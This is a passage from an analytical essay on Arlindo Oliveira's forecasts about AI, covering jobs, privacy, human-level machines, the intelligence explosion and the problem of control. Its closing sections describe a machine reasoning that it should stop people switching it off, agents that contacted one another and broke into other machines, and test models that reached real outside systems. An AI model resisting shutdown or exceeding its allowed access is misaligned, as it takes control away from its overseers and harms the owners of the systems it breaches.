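In his lecture, Oliveira explained why he expected concentration. He said that at least 90% of AI's commercial value came from analysing large amounts of data, and that this sustained the world's five largest companies, each worth more than $500 billion. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. Such companies could also afford the best people. Oliveira advised any university that still had a well-known AI researcher to try hard to keep them, because Google, Facebook or Microsoft would probably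 poach them.

In call centres, at least, many companies are competing rather than one dominating the field. *Where will call center workers go* counts dozens of young companies with a combined value of more than $30 billion. But companies like these can build their products on general language models, and only a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the leading ones. A separate winner in each field was a natural expectation in 2018, when a system that could drive a car could not read an X-ray. Now the same model can answer calls, check contracts and write software, and concentration has moved to the few companies that supply such models across many fields. Training a leading model also takes more computing power than most companies can pay for, which may keep rivals out more effectively than a lack of data.

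Competition among AI suppliers affects who benefits. In an invented example, a bank pays $5 for each of 10 million calls a year, and AI can answer them for 10 cents each, saving $49 million. If many suppliers compete, the price falls towards 10 cents and the bank or its customers keep most of the saving. A single supplier could charge $4.90, keep $48 million and leave the bank with $1 million. The people who used to answer the calls get nothing in either case, so breaking up monopolies would not be enough to share the gains as Oliveira wanted.

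Neither Lusa nor INESC-ID mentions any remedy in the book, such as a tax, a guaranteed income or a competition rule, but both accounts are short and could have left one out. In the lecture, Oliveira noted that the European Parliament had asked for an analysis of what would happen if a large part of the population had no job, and that the European Commission had taken up almost none of the Parliament's suggestions, but he offered none of his own. The 2025 study by FFMS proposes incentives to retrain, with income support for workers while they do it. This depends on people in declining occupations being able to learn the new jobs in time, which Oliveira doubted.

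### Privacy

When Azevedo asked whether privacy would end, Oliveira said it would become scarcer, but people did not seem to value it much. He said they worried about it now and then but carried on using Facebook and Google. He used the same observation against Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli writer whose books include *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. Harari writes about "dataism", which Oliveira summed up as a dependence on data in which people count as little more than a source of data and economic value. Oliveira thought Harari had a point, but that many more people would be running away if things were so bad.

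This is a poor argument against Harari, who worries partly because he expects people to hand over their data willingly in return for convenience and good advice.

Inferring what people value from what they do online is also risky. Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behaviour the "privacy paradox", and Oliveira resolves it by trusting the behaviour. But behaviour changes with the way a choice is set up. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and others a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered each group a swap. About half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of the others gave up $2 to become anonymous. If people had a fixed price for privacy, the card they started with should not have mattered.

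The American legal scholar Daniel Solove goes further and denies that there is a paradox. He argues that somebody who posts a holiday photo is judging one small risk in one situation, and that this reveals little about how much they value privacy in general.

Perhaps the best objection comes from Oliveira's own 2018 lecture, in which he called it a mirage to think that anyone could use technology without giving data to the big companies. If that is true, people who keep using Google may have no acceptable alternative, and their behaviour is weak evidence that they don't care about privacy. It does suggest that most of them will not give up much convenience to protect it.

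Oliveira expected that legislation would probably have to stop the loss of privacy from becoming dangerous, which implies that individual choices will not be enough. Otherwise, he thought a more transparent society would be essentially positive, though he accepted that others would disagree. But the transparency he described is mostly one-sided, because people reveal more and more about themselves to companies, while companies, as he complained in the same interview, remain opaque about how they hire.

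## Human-level machines and the far future

Oliveira's warnings about work and wealth concern the next few decades, but the essay also looks further ahead. According to Lusa's report, as copied by mundo1phone, he considers it "reasonable" to expect that "probably before the end of the 21st century" some systems will behave much like humans, or even indistinguishably from them, in a wide range of circumstances.

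This forecast is only about behaviour, so a machine could fulfil it without being conscious. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar standard in 1950. As Oliveira explained it in his June 2018 lecture, anyone who talks to a computer and a person, both hidden behind a wall, and can't tell them apart has to accept that the computer is intelligent.

Language models have since passed a version of this test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked judges to chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes and then pick the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. Five minutes of typing is a small part of human behaviour, and no robot can yet pass for a person in a kitchen or on a building site. Oliveira didn't list the circumstances his forecast covers, so nobody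 can say exactly when it will have come true. But his forecast now looks cautious, because he allowed 80 years and machines managed the conversational part in about six.

### Starships, embryos and descendants

Oliveira also thinks it "unlikely" that the human body will remain the only support for human intelligence. This matters most for his ideas about space, because he expects a voyage to a habitable planet around another star to take "many centuries". The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so the trip would take about 425 years even at a hundredth of the speed of light, which is far faster than any spacecraft has flown. Generations of passengers would live and die on board.

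His alternative is to send "autonomous and intelligent computers" with human genetic information, which they would use on arrival to synthesise embryos and populate the new world. The information would be easy to carry, because a human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each and would fit into 750 megabytes, much less than a phone holds. The other steps are far harder, since nobody has built a complete human genome from scratch or brought a baby to term outside a womb, and the machines would also have to bring up the first children.

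According to Lusa's report, Oliveira concludes that AIs this advanced would be more than partners in building the society of the future. They would be "to a certain extent, our descendants", representing human nature in distant times and places. His earlier book, *The Digital Mind*, left the matter more open. MIT Learn's podcast description of the book includes his view that it is difficult to argue digital minds will not come, followed by the question of whether they will be our partners or our rivals.

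Calling machines our descendants makes it easier to accept that they might replace us, since most parents are happy for their children to outlive and surpass them. But the comparison works only if the machines inherit what people care about, and Oliveira told Azevedo that nobody knew how to combine learning systems with high-level rules. The starship is the hardest case because nobody on Earth could step in if the machines were raising the children badly. Even from the nearest star, sending a question home and getting an answer would take more than eight years.

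### The brain as a computer

Oliveira gave his reasons for thinking any of this possible in the 2018 lecture. His argument has two premises:

1. Any computation that one computer can do, another can do too, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a computer.

It follows that a machine can, in principle, do whatever a brain does. The first premise goes back to Turing, who proved in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other if it has a description of how the other works. This is why a modern phone can run games written for a 1980s console. Oliveira traced the second premise to the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes but mostly asserted it, and told his audience they could look up the mathematical questions elsewhere.

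"Enough time" could be a serious catch, because a machine that needed a thousand years to answer a question would be useless. Oliveira replied with a comparison of raw speed that he credited to the mathematician John von Neumann. A modern processor had about a billion transistors working in nanoseconds. The brain has roughly a million times as many synapses (the connections between neurons), but each is about a million times slower:

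processor: 10⁹ transistors × 10⁹ operations a second = 10¹⁸

brain: 10¹⁵ synapses × 10³ operations a second = 10¹⁸

The totals are equal, but the comparison assumes that a synapse does no more than a transistor, which is doubtful. Oliveira added that the raw capacity was not useful by itself, because nobody knew what processing to run on it.

The main objection to the second premise is that the brain may do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose argued this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose said that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their minds can't be following such rules. The usual reply is that they can see it only if they already know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules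 of their own mind. There is also no known physical process in the brain that requires abilities a computer lacks. Penrose's objection looks weak, but it shows that the premise needs an argument.

Oliveira could also have used the weaker premise that a computer can simulate the brain closely enough, whether or not the brain is itself a computer. The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated mind would no more understand anything than a simulated storm would make anyone wet. He may be right about consciousness, but his objection doesn't affect a forecast about behaviour.

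Oliveira described brain simulation as one of the routes to human-level AI. Researchers would cut a brain into slices, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and rebuild the network of neurons in a computer, a process that destroys the original brain. He said this was still far off even for a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts.

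Engineers built today's systems by a different route, training large networks on text. Oliveira has since compared brains with such systems too. INESC-ID's *Arlindo Oliveira addresses machine learning, AI and societal change on "Despolariza"* (2026) opens with a line from the podcast: "The human brain is also a statistical machine." This is a fair answer to those who dismiss language models as mere statistics, but two statistical machines can still differ greatly in what they can do.

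### Whether intelligence needs a body

Another objection is that although the brain computes, it can't become intelligent on its own. In an essay in the June 2019 Culturgest booklet by Russell and colleagues, Oliveira reported that many scientists believe an intelligence comparable to ours requires a body that interacts with its surroundings. On this view, an ordinary computer could never have such intelligence, but a robot might.

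Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, found little evidence for this. In the same booklet he pointed out that nearly all the progress in perception and speech recognition had come without bodies. He added that people who lack one or more senses would strongly object if told that they had no real cognitive abilities. This second argument is weaker than it looks, since someone blind from birth still has a body and has used it to explore the world. But language models now write, program and prove theorems without having a body, so the objection that AI needs one fails for much intellectual work.

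The idea that a body matters is more plausible for physical skills. According to *Physical AI*, a notice from Técnico's computer science department (DEI), Oliveira now thinks the next big revolution in AI may come from robotics. If he is right, a body matters for the part of his 2100 forecast that has not yet come true.

### "Idiots savants"

Oliveira's contribution to the booklet, *Inteligência Artificial Geral: ficção científica ou futura realidade?* ("Artificial general intelligence: science fiction or future reality?"), is much more cautious than the book. He called existing systems a kind of "idiots savants", very good at one task but unable to handle the complexity of the real world. A program that finds cancer in scans has no empathy for the patients and doesn't care if somebody switches it off. He wrote that AGI might well never exist, and that people might see only specialised systems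 for decades or even centuries.

This seems to conflict with the book's forecast, made earlier the same year, of humanlike behaviour before 2100. Part of the difference is that the essay sets a higher standard. It requires systems to have their own motivations, understand why their tasks matter and be conscious, and a machine could behave like a person without any of this. But the essay also expresses doubt that machines will ever be flexible and creative, which are qualities that show in behaviour. If only single-task systems existed in 2100, the book's forecast would be wrong.

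Still, the two texts don't contradict each other, because the outcome described in the essay can't be ruled out even if the one in the book is probable. Someone who puts the chance of humanlike machines by 2100 at 70% must also accept a 30% chance that there won't be any. The texts differ in emphasis, and a reader of the essay alone would have come away much more sceptical.

The book's description of single-task systems was accurate in 2019, but general language models have since made it badly out of date. In an October 2026 talk, Oliveira warned that AI platforms already convey all the knowledge that universities teach, according to António Cerca Martins (2026) in *Tudo o que aprendem na universidade podem aprender com a IA* ("Everything you learn at university you can learn with AI").

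A comparison by André Martins, another Técnico researcher who wrote for the booklet, helps to explain why the change was hard to foresee. He likened the AI of 2019 to the pyramids of Giza, which took extraordinary effort but used crude techniques. He thought such techniques could no more produce AGI than the pyramid builders could have built the Empire State Building. But much of the progress since then has come from scaling up existing techniques, with larger networks, more data and more computing power.

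Oliveira's essay also gives a harder test for machines, which is to discover relativity, write *Os Lusíadas* (Portugal's national epic) or compose Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. He wrote that this was unthinkable at the time, but that nobody could guarantee it would always be so. In mathematics, machines have since come much closer to such achievements than he could have expected. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

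These results are new knowledge, so they counter the claim that computers could never create anything new, which Oliveira attributes to the 19th-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. But they mostly settle questions that people had already asked. Einstein's achievement was different, because he gave up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Today's models were trained on texts about relativity, so a fair test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it arrived at the theory.

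The evidence from biology is less clear. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 of its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen told CNN in October 2026 that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

By September 2025, Oliveira had changed his expectations. In an article for Público that month, summarised in DEI's *AI and future knowledge*, he argued that AI may soon surpass human scientists at creating knowledge. INESC-ID's *The Scientists of the future?* adds that he described experts as deeply divided, with some convinced that the models would never go beyond predicting probabilities.

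### The intelligence explosion

Even in his cautious 2019 essay, Oliveira wrote that an intelligence explosion was "not absurd". The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. In this scenario, people build a machine that can design a more intelligent one, which can design a better one still, and so on, possibly leading to superintelligence. In the 2018 lecture, Oliveira called the first such machine the last invention people would have to make. It would think faster than a person, with more data and without rest, and would be easy to copy. He also saw no good reason to place humans at the top of the scale of intelligence rather than somewhere in the middle.

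Whether this becomes an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series fits into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months). If each takes 12 months, progress is steady, and if the easy improvements run out, it slows down. Oliveira didn't say in the lecture or the essay which he expected. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, so the process Good described has at least partly begun, but people still direct the work.

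### Keeping control

At the launch, Oliveira said that understanding intelligence was probably humanity's great challenge, according to Instituto Superior Técnico. He also said that if humans went extinct, intelligence would be the cause. That could apply to nuclear war as well as AI, but he also expected the most intelligent species to rule the Earth. By that reasoning, machines would rule if they became more intelligent than people.

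This was the danger Russell put first in the Culturgest booklet. He asked how people could make sure that machines more powerful than themselves never have power over them, and he thought this was possible only with a new technical approach to AI. He illustrated the problem with the existing approach using social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks had spread discord, probably without anyone intending it. In *Human Compatible*, published later in 2019, he proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain unsure what these are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision suggests that it was about to do something unwanted. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

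André Martins didn't expect machines to become more intelligent than people any time soon. He thought the nearest dangers were that people would overrate the technology, fail to understand its faults and biases, and misuse it. Russell partly agreed, since he was more hopeful about solving the control problem than about stopping malicious use. Martins was right that misuse would come first, but rapid progress since 2019 has weakened his reason for putting superintelligence aside.

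Russell's other worry was that people would hand the running of civilisation to machines and stop learning how to do it themselves. Oliveira had raised the same possibility in his lecture, but more as an open question. He wondered whether such systems might one day be better than society at setting political goals and making regulations.

Lusa's account of the book includes warnings about jobs and inequality but no method for controlling machines more capable than people. In the Expresso interview about the book, Oliveira offered explainable systems, research on adding rules, and legislation against discrimination. These would help with hiring software, which an employer can inspect and replace, but they are not enough for a machine that can resist correction.

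### Oliveira on risk since ChatGPT

Oliveira's confidence in AI's abilities grew long before he sounded more worried about it. In an interview with Dinheiro Vivo, while the European Union was still working on its AI Act, he agreed with those who thought the risks were exaggerated. Some critics were calling for a moratorium on AI development, but he found the alarm premature and said existing AI was much less powerful than it seemed.

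In March 2024 he told the magazine Mais Educativa, in *A relação Homem vs. Máquina* ("The relationship between human and machine"), that human control over AI was "total" for the moment. He found it hard to predict whether people would ever lose control, but said that if they did, legislation would deal with it by imposing specific rules. This is the weakest part of his position, because the legislation has to come before control is lost. A law can make a company test its system or switch it off only while somebody is still able to do so.

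He has worried more consistently about AI's effects on its users. In a radio discussion reported in DEI's *An unexpected risk associated with the use of AI?*, he warned that people might become lazy. In a January essay, Oliveira (2026) lists over-reliance, loss of skills, surveillance and new inequality as risks. He argues for aligning innovation with human values instead of slowing it down, and doesn't mention loss of control. But the organisers had asked about human resilience, so the omission may be weak evidence of his views.

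That September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. *"Risco catastrófico". Políticos e investigadores preocupados com alertas sobre IA* (2026), from the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, describes growing concern among politicians and experts in response. The next day RTP published an interview with Oliveira, *Investigador português admite riscos conceptuais da IA e apela à regulamentação* (2026) ("Portuguese researcher admits conceptual risks of AI and calls for regulation"). He said that there was no "zero risk" in AI safety and control, and that the use of AI systems needed regulation. He placed Coxon's opinion within a wide spectrum that also included people who saw a reasonable probability of such a catastrophe.

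He also said the danger could come from agents, which have enough autonomy to act in the real world. In recent cases, he said, some had "decided" to talk to one another and then to break into other machines. In the 2024 interview he had said that the models completely lacked the plans, goals and motivations behind human language. But an agent can evidently do harm while pursuing a task somebody gave it, even if it has no goals of its own.

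Oliveira still didn't think these events had happened completely outside human control, because people had put the agents in an environment designed to test them. This is only partly reassuring, because people who set up a test don't always control where the agents go. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.
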